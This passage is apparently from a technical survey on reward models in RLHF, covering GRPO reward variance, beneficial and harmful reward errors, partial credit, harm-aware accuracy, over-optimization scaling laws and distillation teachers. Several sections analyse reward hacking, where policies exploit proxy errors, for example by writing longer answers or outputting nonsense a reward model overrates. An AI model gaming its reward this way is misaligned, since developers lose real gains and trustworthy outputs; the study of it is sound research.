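In *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025) respond directly to the theorems. Before each GRPO update, their method replaces the scores in a group with the highest-variance scores that keep the same average and never reverse the order of two answers. In the solution, the top answers always get the maximum score, the bottom answers get the minimum, and any in between share a single value. They report that this makes training considerably faster than with ordinary GRPO.

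Higher variance can't be the whole reason, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so doubling every adjusted score's distance from the average would leave the advantages unchanged. The method also changes the pattern of the scores by erasing most distinctions among good answers and among bad ones and separating the two groups more clearly. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may also help explain why GRPO works well with simple rules that mark answers as right or wrong.

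## Can a reward model's errors speed up learning?

In theory, a reward model's errors can speed up learning. If a policy often gives a mediocre answer and rarely gives the best one, perfectly correct rewards can make it settle on the mediocre answer for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score avoids this delay. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, by a Princeton group that includes Razin, proves this for simple policies and sorts reward errors into harmful, benign and beneficial ones. The group's experiments with language models give less direct support. One shows that giving half credit for half-right answers can hold a policy back. In another, a version of accuracy that ignores errors unlikely to do harm predicts training results only slightly better than ordinary accuracy does.

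### How a mediocre answer delays training

The group's main example has five possible answers to one prompt. The best has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and the other three have −1. The policy is tabular and trained without a KL penalty, so each answer's logit changes at a rate equal to its probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. The table compares training on the true rewards with training on a reward model whose only error is scoring the mediocre answer −1.

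| Answer | Initial probability | True reward | Logit change with true rewards | Score with the error | Logit change with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | 1 | 0.050 | 1 | 0.095 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.400 | −1 | −0.050 |
| Each of three poor answers | 0.15 | −1 | −0.150 | −1 | −0.015 |

(Logit changes are per unit of time at the start of training.)

With the true rewards, the average score is initially 0. The best answer has a slightly larger advantage than the mediocre one, but the mediocre answer is ten times as likely, so its logit rises eight times as fast. The best answer loses probability even though its logit is rising. As the poor answers disappear, the average climbs toward 0.8, and soon the policy gives the mediocre answer almost every time. The best answer still scores 0.2 above the average, but it is now so rare that its logit barely moves. In a numerical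 solution, its probability falls from 5% to about 0.02%, and the policy takes more than 30,000 units of time to reach the best answer.

With the reward model's error, the average score starts at −0.9, and only the best answer scores above it. After about 15 units of time, the policy has a 90% chance of giving the best answer.

With the error, the true reward falls slightly at first because the policy is giving up the mediocre answer, which has a true reward of 0.8. For roughly the first dozen units of time, training on the true rewards produces a better policy. The error therefore doesn't help a developer who stops training early or would be satisfied with the mediocre answer.

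This delay is different from the one caused by low reward variance at the start of training. The initial variance is 0.82 with the true rewards and 0.19 with the error, so the true rewards look better by that measure, even though they lead to the delay. Their variance collapses later, once the policy gives nearly the same answer every time.

### The theorem and its conditions

The group's main theorem states that the delay can be arbitrarily long. Let $p$ be the initial probability of the best answer. Let $t_{\text{true}}$ be the time until the policy's average true reward is within a small margin of the maximum when training on the true rewards, and $t_{\text{error}}$ the same time when the mediocre answer gets the lowest score. Then

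$$t_{\text{true}} \geq c_1\, p^{-14/13}, \qquad t_{\text{error}} \leq c_2\, p^{-1},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the rewards and other details of the setting but can't cancel the difference in exponents. For any length of time $T$, the gap between the two exceeds $T$ if $p$ is small enough.

The exponents are close, so the guaranteed ratio between the two times grows slowly. Making the best answer 1,000 times rarer raises the lower bound on the time with the true rewards about 1,700-fold, and the upper bound on the time with the error 1,000-fold. The proof also requires strict conditions. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the best answer must start with a probability below about one in a million, and the poor answers must have a total probability between 4% and 8%. The example above has a very long delay without meeting these conditions, so the effect can occur outside the conditions of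 the proof.

This theorem also assumes exact gradients, but in real training the policy learns only from the answers it samples. With the error in place, a policy that never samples the best answer gets −1 every time and learns nothing. In the example, four sampled answers would not include the best one 81% of the time. If the best answer had a probability of one in a million, a real training run would probably never find it with either reward. The researchers repeated the five-answer experiment with sampled answers and saw similar delays, but the best answer was never that rare.

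The benefit also depends on the training algorithm. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, describe the same trap in a problem with three answers worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%, ordinary policy gradient moved toward the second-best answer and took over 7,000 steps to move away. They attribute this to the worst answer, which lowers the average and makes the second-best answer look better than average. Their method gives very little weight to answers that are both unlikely and worse than average, and it escaped much faster from the same starting point.

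Such a method reduces the need for helpful mistakes in the reward model. Mei and Osband's guarantee doesn't cover policies that share parameters across prompts, as language models do, and they give an example where such a policy gets stuck. But when they trained a small neural network to recognize handwritten digits, their method recovered from bad starting points faster than ordinary policy gradient.

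GRPO may strengthen the bias toward likely answers. In a simple test problem, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that GRPO favored choices that were already more likely under the initial policy, whereas REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, did not.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

The Princeton group describes five kinds of error. Each error's effect on learning depends on whether the wrong score raises the probability of an answer, and on what the policy would otherwise have learned.

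| Error | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A poor answer scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the policy can learn to give the poor answer |
| A poor but likely answer scores above average, though below the best one | Harmful: the policy can stall on the poor answer |
| An answer gets a wrong score that is below the initial average | Benign, unless it is the best answer |
| An answer that the policy almost never gives gets a wrong score | Benign |
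| A mediocre answer, likelier than the best one, gets a low score | Beneficial: the policy avoids stalling on it |

The first kind is the familiar cause of reward hacking. The second is the beneficial error in reverse. If the answer worth 0.8 in the example were worth −1 instead, a reward model that still gave it 0.8 would cause the same long delay. This error can do harm even when the reward model correctly gives the best answer the highest score.

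The first benign kind includes mistakes such as scoring a bad answer −0.5 instead of −0.9 when the average is 0. The answer loses probability either way, but the mistake shifts the average a little, so it can still affect how fast the probabilities of the other answers change.

Whether the second kind of error is benign depends on how long training lasts. The group proves that wrong scores for sufficiently rare answers barely change the policy, but the probability below which this holds shrinks exponentially with training time. A rare answer that scores well for long enough can become common, and then the error is no longer benign. *Checking the Checkers* reports a similar pattern in a controlled experiment, where the harm from wrongly rewarding a feature of the answers depended on the extra reward it earned multiplied by how often the policy used it at the start.

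An error's category therefore depends on the policy as well as the scores. The same low score for a mediocre answer helps a policy that gives that answer half the time and has no effect on one that never gives it.

### What changes when answers share features

Unlike a tabular policy, a language model shares its parameters across answers, so training on one answer also affects similar ones. To study this, the group uses linear softmax policies, in which each answer has a fixed list of numbers $\phi(y)$, its features, and its logit is the inner product of those features with the policy's parameters. The logit of answer $y$ then changes at the rate

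$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(r(z)-V\big)\,\langle \phi(z),\phi(y)\rangle,$$

where $V$ is the average score and the sum runs over all answers. An answer that scores above average now raises the logits of answers with similar features and lowers the logits of those with opposed ones.

The delay gets worse if the best and mediocre answers have opposed features, because each step toward the mediocre answer directly lowers the probability of the best one. For some initial policies, the average true reward never reaches the mediocre answer's, even though some parameter values would make the policy give the best answer almost every time.

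If the mediocre answer and the best answer have similar features, the problem can disappear, because learning the mediocre answer also makes the best one more likely. If they are similar enough, a low score for the mediocre answer can stop the policy from ever learning to give the best answer reliably, so the error does harm instead of helping.

This seems especially relevant to language models. A proof with one faulty step has a lot in common with a correct proof, so punishing it severely might also make the correct proof less likely. A vague, safe reply probably has less in common with a specific and useful one, so giving it a low score is more likely to help. The theory gives no practical way to tell which case applies to two real answers, because a language model's features change during training.

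### When half credit holds a policy back

The theory matters in practice when a task has several requirements and developers must decide whether to reward answers that meet only some of them. The group tested this on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with two instructions from IFBench, a set of precise instructions that a program can check. They added the same two instructions to 4,000 ordinary prompts and trained the model with GRPO, sampling 96 answers per prompt. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

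In one pair of instructions, the response had to start with a verb, and each word had to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. The model initially followed one much more often than the other. With half credit, it learned only the easier one, whereas the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. In the other pair, the response had to include exactly 13 numbers and put each word on a new line. The model was about equally likely to follow either instruction at the start, and both rewards worked well. The same contrast appeared with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, using different pairs.

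However, the all-or-nothing reward taught Qwen both instructions in only about half of the runs, and in the rest the model learned neither. The outcome depended on whether the model happened to produce enough fully correct answers early on. The all-or-nothing reward is still the better choice if only fully correct answers are useful and the developer can repeat failed runs. Half credit is safer if answers that follow only one instruction are still useful.

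Half credit wasn't always harmful when one instruction was much easier at first. In two further tests with Qwen that began this way, the model quickly learned both instructions with half credit. The all-or-nothing reward worked in one of these tests and failed in the other. One test again used the instruction to start with a verb, now paired with counting from 10 to 50 in multiples of 7. The difficulty of the easier instruction therefore can't fully explain when half credit does harm. The group tried several pairs for each model and reported those they considered representative, so the results don't show how often half credit causes trouble.

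The group treats full correctness as the true goal, so half credit overrates incomplete answers, and the experiment is an example of a harmful error. But if an answer that follows one instruction really is half as good as a fully correct one, then the all-or-nothing reward is wrong, and the successful runs are examples of a beneficial error.

Partial credit can also help. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) had a language model check each requirement separately and used the share met as the reward. This raised scores on IFEval, another test of precise instructions, by up to 11.1 points. Averaging several judgments reduces the noise from a checker that sometimes makes mistakes, whereas the group's experiment used a program to check each instruction.

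Dash and colleagues also work out when partial credit is guaranteed to bring a training step closer to the ideal one. Suppose a single overall judgment wrongly accepts 20% of failing answers, while separate judgments on five requirements are each right 95% of the time. The guarantee then covers failing answers that meet at most one requirement. Failing answers that meet two or more earn too much undeserved credit for it to hold. Dash and colleagues analyze only the accuracy of a single step, not whether the policy will later stall.

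Earlier work cited by the Princeton group looked at initial policies that almost never give a fully correct answer. Training them with partial credit first and then the all-or-nothing reward gave better results than using the all-or-nothing reward throughout.

### Harm-aware accuracy

The group also used the theory to change how accuracy counts errors. For pairs of answers, its harm-aware accuracy is

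$$\mathrm{HAcc}(r) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\in S} \mathbb{1}\Big[r(x,y^-) < \max\big\{r(x,y^+),\, \bar V(x)\big\}\Big].$$

Here $S$ is the set of test pairs, $y^+$ is the better answer, $y^-$ is the worse one, and $\bar V(x)$ is the average score of ten answers that the initial policy gives to the prompt. Unlike plain accuracy, harm-aware accuracy doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the worse answer scores below the policy's average. Suppose the better answer scores −0.1, the worse one scores 0.2, and the policy averages 0.4. This ranking is an error only under plain accuracy, because training would make both answers less likely.

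Harm-aware accuracy can be too lenient. If the better answer in a pair is excellent, giving it a below-average score does harm, but the measure may still count the pair as correct. It can't detect such cases because its only information about quality is which answer in each pair is better.

The group trained four small language models with each of 13 public reward models, using RLOO and about 9,800 prompts from UltraFeedback. They repeated each run three times, with ArmoRM as the ground truth. The table shows the Spearman correlation, calculated from the published results, between each kind of accuracy and the gain in ground truth reward. It also shows how much of the largest available gain a developer would miss by choosing the reward model that scores highest on each kind of accuracy.

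| Initial policy | Correlation, plain | Correlation, harm-aware | Gain missed, plain | Gain missed, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | about 0.4 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy did better than plain accuracy for the two Llama models, but its best correlation was only about 0.4, and both measures had negative correlations for OLMo. With 13 reward models, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and none of these does. The smaller loss for the Llama models also comes from a single change in the top-ranked reward model, from Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B under plain accuracy to GRM-Llama3.2-3B under harm-aware accuracy. GRM-Llama3.2-3B happened to be the best choice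 for both Llama models, but the same change made the result worse for OLMo.

For Qwen, the two measures are almost identical, with the same value for 10 of the 13 reward models. This Qwen model had only been pretrained, so its answers probably scored below nearly all the answers in the test pairs, leaving almost no errors to excuse. Harm-aware accuracy can therefore add little when the initial policy is much weaker than the models that wrote the test answers.

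Neither measure predicted the worst failures. The reward model internlm2-1_8b-reward had a plain accuracy of 83%, the sixth highest of the 13, and produced the best result for OLMo, but it made two of the other policies much worse. After training with it, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct won less than 1% of comparisons with its original version, as judged by a GPT model, and Qwen won 19%. The reward model's harm-aware accuracy was 85% for both this Llama policy and the policy it improved most. Over-optimization is a likely cause of the failures.

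The group also tried weighting each test pair by how likely the policy was to give those answers, which should reduce the influence of benign errors on rare answers, but this didn't consistently help. The choice of prompts mattered more. When they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts, both kinds of accuracy predicted the results much less well, and the correlations were negative.

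The choice of ground truth made an even larger difference. In one test with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the group replaced ArmoRM with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the ground truth. The published results then give correlations of 0.76 for plain accuracy and 0.89 for harm-aware accuracy, much higher than in the main experiment. Five of the 13 reward models tested belong to the same Skywork series as the new ground truth, and they produced the five largest gains. Without them, the correlations drop to 0.51 and 0.67, based on only eight reward models. Harm-aware accuracy had the higher correlation with both ground truths, but the low correlations in the main experiment may partly reflect the choice of ArmoRM to stand in for human judges.

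## When does accuracy matter most?

Accuracy matters most when a method uses only the order of the scores, and when training runs long enough for the policy to start producing outputs that the reward model scores wrongly. In best-of-N sampling, no reward model can do better than a perfectly accurate one. In long policy gradient runs, better reward models raise the peak of the true reward and delay its decline. But even very high accuracy can't rule out a decline, because rare errors barely affect accuracy and optimization can make them common.

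### Methods that use only the order of the scores

Training methods differ in how much of a reward model's output they use.

| Method | What it takes from the scores | Can squeezing the scores, without reordering them, change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N sampling | Which of the N answers scores highest | No |
| DPO on pairs built from scores | Which answer is chosen and which is rejected | No |
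| GRPO | Each score's distance from the group average, in standard deviations | Yes, except in groups of two |
| PPO and RLOO | Each score's distance from a baseline | Yes |

Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for best-of-N sampling. Suppose the policy draws the answers $y_1,\dots,y_N$, and let $\hat y_r$ be the one that reward model $r$ scores highest. If $r$ ranks every pair correctly, $\hat y_r$ also has the highest ground truth reward of the N answers. Any other reward model $r'$ has to choose from the same answers, so

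$$r_G(x,\hat y_r) = \max_{i} r_G(x,y_i) \;\geq\; r_G(x,\hat y_{r'}).$$

This is true for every possible draw, so it is also true on average. The argument does not use the sizes of the gaps between scores.

Which of two reward models is better can depend on the method. In the earlier example with four answers, reward model A is perfectly accurate, and B swaps the second-best and third-best answers. Policy gradient initially raises the true reward about 20 times as fast with B as with A. With best-of-4 sampling, A is far better. The policy's average true reward is 0.30 with A, −0.27 with B and −0.35 without a reward model. B does worse because in about two thirds of draws the four samples don't include the best answer, and B then ranks the third-best answer above the second-best.

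When a reward model builds the preference pairs for DPO, as in Frick and colleagues' Chatbot Arena experiment, a perfectly accurate one produces the same pairs as the ground truth reward. The optimality proof still doesn't extend to DPO, because the final policy also depends on how training on one pair changes the probabilities of other answers. DPO also has the drawback of ignoring the size of the reward gap, so a pair of nearly equal answers enters the loss in the same way as a pair in which one answer is far better.

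Wen and colleagues found that accuracy predicted best-of-N results better than PPO results, especially within single subjects. Accuracy on math prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results on those prompts, but only 0.15 with PPO results. For code, the correlations were 0.72 and 0.53. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts influence one another during PPO training. Best-of-N sampling treats each prompt separately, so a reward model's mistakes on safety questions can't affect the answers to math questions.

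### How over-optimization grows

The best-known measurements of over-optimization come from Gao and colleagues. They optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, using either best-of-N sampling or PPO without a KL penalty. They tracked the policy's score from the gold reward model that had labeled the proxies' training data.

They measured the amount of optimization by the distance $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ between the optimized policy and the initial one. For best-of-N sampling, the KL divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is about 1.8 for N = 16 and 10 for N = 60,000. Two simple curves fit the gain in gold score:

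$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and on the method. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how much the policy gains per unit of distance at first, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then found that it held up to N = 60,000.

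The curves show averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less regular. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. A proxy with 12 million parameters chose "A sponge" (gold score 0.48) from 10 answers, one about a tornado (−0.34) from 100, and one about a pothole (0.55) from 30,000. The pothole answer had the highest gold score of all the selected answers.

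Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. If $\alpha$ stays the same, halving $\beta$ doubles both the best-of-N peak and the distance at which it occurs. For PPO, a single $\alpha$ fitted reward models of every size, and only $\beta$ changed. Because $\log d$ is zero at a distance of 1, the fitted curves show the same gain for all the reward models there, and the advantage of the larger ones grows as the policy moves further away. (The formula is unreliable at very short distances, where its slope becomes infinite.) The length of training therefore affects how much reward model quality matters. The Pythia experiments are consistent with this, since some less accurate reward models did well in the first epochs and fell behind later.

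A reward model's size is related to its accuracy, but they aren't the same thing. Gao and colleagues suspected that reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs would be equally robust, whether that loss came from size or from more data, and found weak evidence for this. More data raised the gold score and reduced over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but training four times on the same 2,000 didn't.

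Adding a KL penalty to PPO had much the same effect as stopping early. The policy stayed closer to its starting point, but its gold score at any distance was no higher. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### What later studies confirmed and changed

The same curve describes DPO and similar methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score. The formula from reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length changed the balance between KL divergence and win rate but didn't prevent over-optimization, and may have made it worse.

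Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat optimization as choosing among answers whose true quality is normally distributed, using what a set of comparisons reveals about it. The gain in true reward, $\Delta$, then satisfies

$$\Delta \;\leq\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

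where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. When $K$ is the smaller term, the policy could still gain by moving further. Once $K$ exceeds the other term, the data can't support any further gain, and more optimization only risks exploiting the proxy. The bound suggests that developers should let the policy move further when they have more comparisons, but only in proportion to the logarithm of their number.

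Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the best gold score each proxy could reach with up to 8,192 sampled answers. For the smallest proxy, a fit based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. A fit based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two logarithmic forms for that proxy. The pattern held when random noise changed a third of the labels, though the fit was slightly worse.

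The returns on data are therefore small. If gains were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, a 500-fold increase in comparisons, the full range of the experiment, would raise the best gain by only about 40%. The measured increase can differ because the fitted curves also include a constant. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy and did not train one, so the result is better supported for best-of-N sampling than for PPO.

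The story-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues used judges that give only a verdict on each pair. The true rating again often fell after a peak. It dropped from peak to end by an average of 60 Elo points with judges that answered directly and 130 with judges that reasoned first. Larger judges trained better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, direct judges of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters led to peaks of 1488, 1549 and 1719. The reasoning judges followed this pattern less closely, with the 8-billion-parameter judge slightly ahead of the 14-billion-parameter one.

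One result from Raychev and colleagues differs from earlier findings on policy size. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes the evidence for this weak dependence on policy size as covering only two sizes. Raychev and colleagues trained four sizes with a reasoning judge. The two smallest policies peaked near the end of about 460 training steps, the 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy at around step 130. The larger policies may have learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses sooner. However, training steps don't measure KL divergence, so a policy that changes faster could peak after fewer steps at the same divergence. Each setting also seems to have been run only once.

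Raychev and colleagues also varied the strength of DPO's KL penalty. The weakest penalty they tried gave the best true rating, peaking at 1122, compared with 357 for the strongest. In those runs, the strong penalty mostly held back useful learning. A developer with a good judge and a limited training budget may lose more by stopping too early than by over-optimizing.

### How much accuracy buys if errors are random

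Wen and colleagues use a simple model to connect accuracy with over-optimization. The proxy reward is the true reward plus noise, $r = r^* + z$. Both parts have a normal distribution, with standard deviations $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma$, and the noise is independent of the true reward. If optimization raises the proxy reward by some amount, the share of that gain that is real is, on average,

$$\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2},$$

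a result that Wen and colleagues take from Gao and colleagues. The rest of the gain comes from selecting answers that had lucky noise. Wen and colleagues call this share the "degree of overoptimization", although a higher value means less over-optimization.

They calculate the matching accuracy numerically, but there is also an exact formula. For two answers, the difference in true reward is proportional to $\sigma_r U$ and the difference in proxy reward to $\sigma_r U + \sigma V$, where $U$ and $V$ are independent standard normal variables. Plotted as a point $(U,V)$, each pair of answers is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The line where the true difference is zero and the line where the proxy difference is zero meet at an angle $\theta$, with $\tan\theta = \sigma/\sigma_r$. The proxy ranks a pair wrongly when the point falls between the two lines, in one of two opposite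 wedges that together cover a share $\theta/\pi$ of all directions. The accuracy is therefore $a = 1-\theta/\pi$, and

$$\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2} = \cos^2\theta = \cos^2\big(\pi(1-a)\big).$$

The square root, $\cos(\pi(1-a))$, is the share of the true gain that best-of-N sampling keeps, for any N, when it uses the proxy instead of the ground truth reward.

| Accuracy | Share of the proxy gain that is real | Share of the achievable true gain |
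|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 66% | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 80% | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 95% | 0.98 | 0.99 |

When a reward model is 66% accurate, more than three quarters of the apparent improvement isn't real, but the policy still gets almost half of the available improvement. Raising accuracy from 60% to 75% more than doubles the true gain, while raising it from 90% to 95% adds about 4%. If errors were random, accuracy would matter a lot for weak reward models but hardly at all for choosing among strong ones.

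Accuracy in this formula means agreement with the truth, which can be higher than agreement with human labels. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time, and the reward models matched 72% of their labels. If errors were independent and equally likely on every pair, each contractor would be right about 84% of the time and the reward models about 82%. The real share of the proxy gain would then be about 0.7 instead of 0.4. This correction is rough, because people and reward models both make more mistakes when the two responses are similar in quality.

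### When the errors aren't random

With normally distributed noise, the true reward keeps rising as long as the proxy reward does, but more slowly. Wen and colleagues found pairs of reward models that lay far from the predicted curve. They also found the declines described earlier, where the true reward fell for nearly every proxy when the ground truth was a reward model trained with 15% of its labels flipped.

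So even errors that start as random label flips don't behave like independent noise in the final scores. This is probably because a reward model generalizes from its training pairs, so one wrong label can change the scores of many similar answers in the same direction, and a policy can move toward all of them at once.

Gao and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the declines in their own experiments. They link the gap between the proxy gain and $\alpha$ to random noise, and they link $\beta$ mostly to answers unlike the reward model's training data. If longer answers are always better in that data, for example, the reward model may learn to prefer longer answers even when they are far longer than any it has seen. Its accuracy on ordinary answers would stay high. The policy in *Nemotron-Cascade* that raised its reward by writing longer answers may be an example.

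An extreme example shows how little accuracy can reveal about such errors. Suppose one in every 1,000 of a policy's answers is nonsense, and a reward model gives nonsense its highest score but ranks all other answers correctly. It misranks only the pairs that include nonsense, so its accuracy on the policy's own answers is 99.8%. Best-of-16 sampling returns nonsense 1.6% of the time, which a developer might not notice. Best-of-1,000 returns it 63% of the time. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block et al., 2025) proves more generally that best-of-N sampling with an imperfect reward model suffers from reward hacking when N is large.

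A KL penalty may not help either. If nonsense scores 0.5 above every other answer and the penalty weight is 0.05, as in the Pythia experiments, the policy that maximizes the penalized objective outputs nonsense at least 95% of the time.

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that a reward model can have a low average error and still make a bad policy optimal. They measure error as the average distance from the true reward on the training distribution, divided by the range of the true reward. If the training distribution gives a total probability of less than $\varepsilon$ to everything a bad policy does, then some reward model with an error below $\varepsilon$ makes that policy optimal. The proof for a single prompt uses a reward model that is exactly right about every answer except the bad policy's, which it gives the maximum score.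 Each mistake is at most the full range of the reward, and the mistakes have a total probability below $\varepsilon$, so the average error is also below $\varepsilon$.

Fluri and colleagues also prove that a low enough error guarantees a good policy if the training distribution gives some probability to everything a policy could do. However, the required error can be tiny. For a single prompt, if the rarest answer has probability $q$ and the average error is $\varepsilon$, the reward model can be wrong about any one answer by at most $\varepsilon/q$. The answer it scores highest is then at most $2\varepsilon/q$ worse than the best one. If $q$ is one in a million, limiting this loss to a tenth of the reward's range requires an average error of at most 0.00000005 of that range. Language models can produce so many different answers that the rarest are far less likely than one in a million.

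The worst-case negative result shows that a harmful reward model with low error exists, but not that ordinary training on preferences would produce it. The smooth curves that Gao and colleagues measured suggest that real reward models usually fail more gradually, and that better ones fail later. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems can remain when training penalizes moving away from the initial policy.

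Developers can reduce the problem by collecting new comparisons of the policy's current answers as it changes and retraining the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimate from their fitted curve that dividing the total distance $d$ equally among $k$ rounds raises the final gold score by $\beta d \log k$, if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimization, but with diminishing gains. Under Gao and colleagues' assumptions, retraining doesn't reduce the part of the loss that comes from random noise, because $\alpha$ includes that part.

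## Do stronger language models supply better training labels?

Developers who distill a model usually choose the strongest available model as the teacher. Experiments that vary the teacher and keep the student fixed show that this is often, but not always, a good choice. Very weak teachers nearly always do worse. Among capable teachers, neither size nor benchmark scores reliably identify the best one, and the largest model in a family often trains a worse student than a medium-sized one. On a fixed budget, many answers from a weak model can also be worth more than a few from a strong one, but the stronger model was the better teacher when each supplied one answer per problem.

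### The capacity gap in image classifiers

Researchers first saw the problem in image classifiers, where the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible label. In *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, Cho and Hariharan (2019) trained students with teachers of increasing size on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The teachers' accuracy kept rising with their size, but the students' accuracy rose and then fell. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, they trained an 18-layer student with teachers of 18, 34, 50 and 152 layers, and the student was less accurate with each larger and more accurate teacher.

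Mirzadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant*, also found that a student can get worse as the gap to its teacher widens. They added a medium-sized "teacher assistant", which learns from the large teacher and then teaches the student. Cho and Hariharan instead stopped the teacher's training early. According to *Densely Guided Knowledge Distillation using Multiple Teacher Assistants* (2020), adding intermediate steps, up to a total of three, improved the student.

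The size of the gap depends partly on the training recipe. *Decoupled Knowledge Distillation* (2022) reduced the problem by changing the loss function while keeping the same teachers. *Knowledge distillation* (Beyer, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) found that design choices earlier papers had left implicit could drastically change how well a large image model teaches a small one. A teacher that looks too strong under one recipe may therefore do well under another. Most of the language model studies below use the same recipe for every student in a comparison, so they can't rule this out.

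### Twenty answer writers and five students

In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had 20 teacher models from seven families write answers to the same 100,000 instructions. They fine-tuned five pretrained student models, with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, separately on each teacher's answers. They tested each student on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which both use a GPT model as judge. The main score is the average of the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the uncorrected win rate on Arena-Hard.

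The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B, the largest of the five students, with a mixture of human-written and synthetic instructions.

| Teacher | Main score | Arena-Hard (%) | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length (%) | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 16.15 | 13.1 | 19.20 | 21.01 |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | 14.90 | 13.7 | 16.09 | 13.70 |
| Gemma-2-27b-it | 13.17 | 12.4 | 13.93 | 13.31 |
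| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.05 | 10.6 | 13.50 | 14.33 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.91 | 8.3 | 9.52 | 10.10 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 8.62 | 6.7 | 10.55 | 10.68 |
| GPT-4 | 5.72 | 4.8 | 6.63 | 5.70 |

Gemma-2-9b-it trained a better student than the 27-billion-parameter Gemma did, but Qwen2.5-72B trained a much better one than Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4 came last by a wide margin. The GPT-4 result comes from only one student and one set of instructions, because the team's larger comparison left GPT-4 out. The GPT-4 models date from 2023 and the open models from 2024, so GPT-4 may not have been the strongest of these models.

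In the larger comparison, all five students learned from each of the other 19 teachers, using 100,000 synthetic instructions. Readers can use the published scores to compare teachers within a family.

| Smaller and larger teacher | Students that did better with the larger one | Average change in main score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B and 70B | 5 of 5 | +1.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | 5 of 5 | +1.4 |
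| Llama 3.1, 70B and 405B | 1 of 5 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2, 1.5B and 7B | 5 of 5 | +5.0 |
| Qwen2, 7B and 72B | 0 of 5 | −1.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 32B | 1 of 5 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 72B | 5 of 5 | +2.5 |
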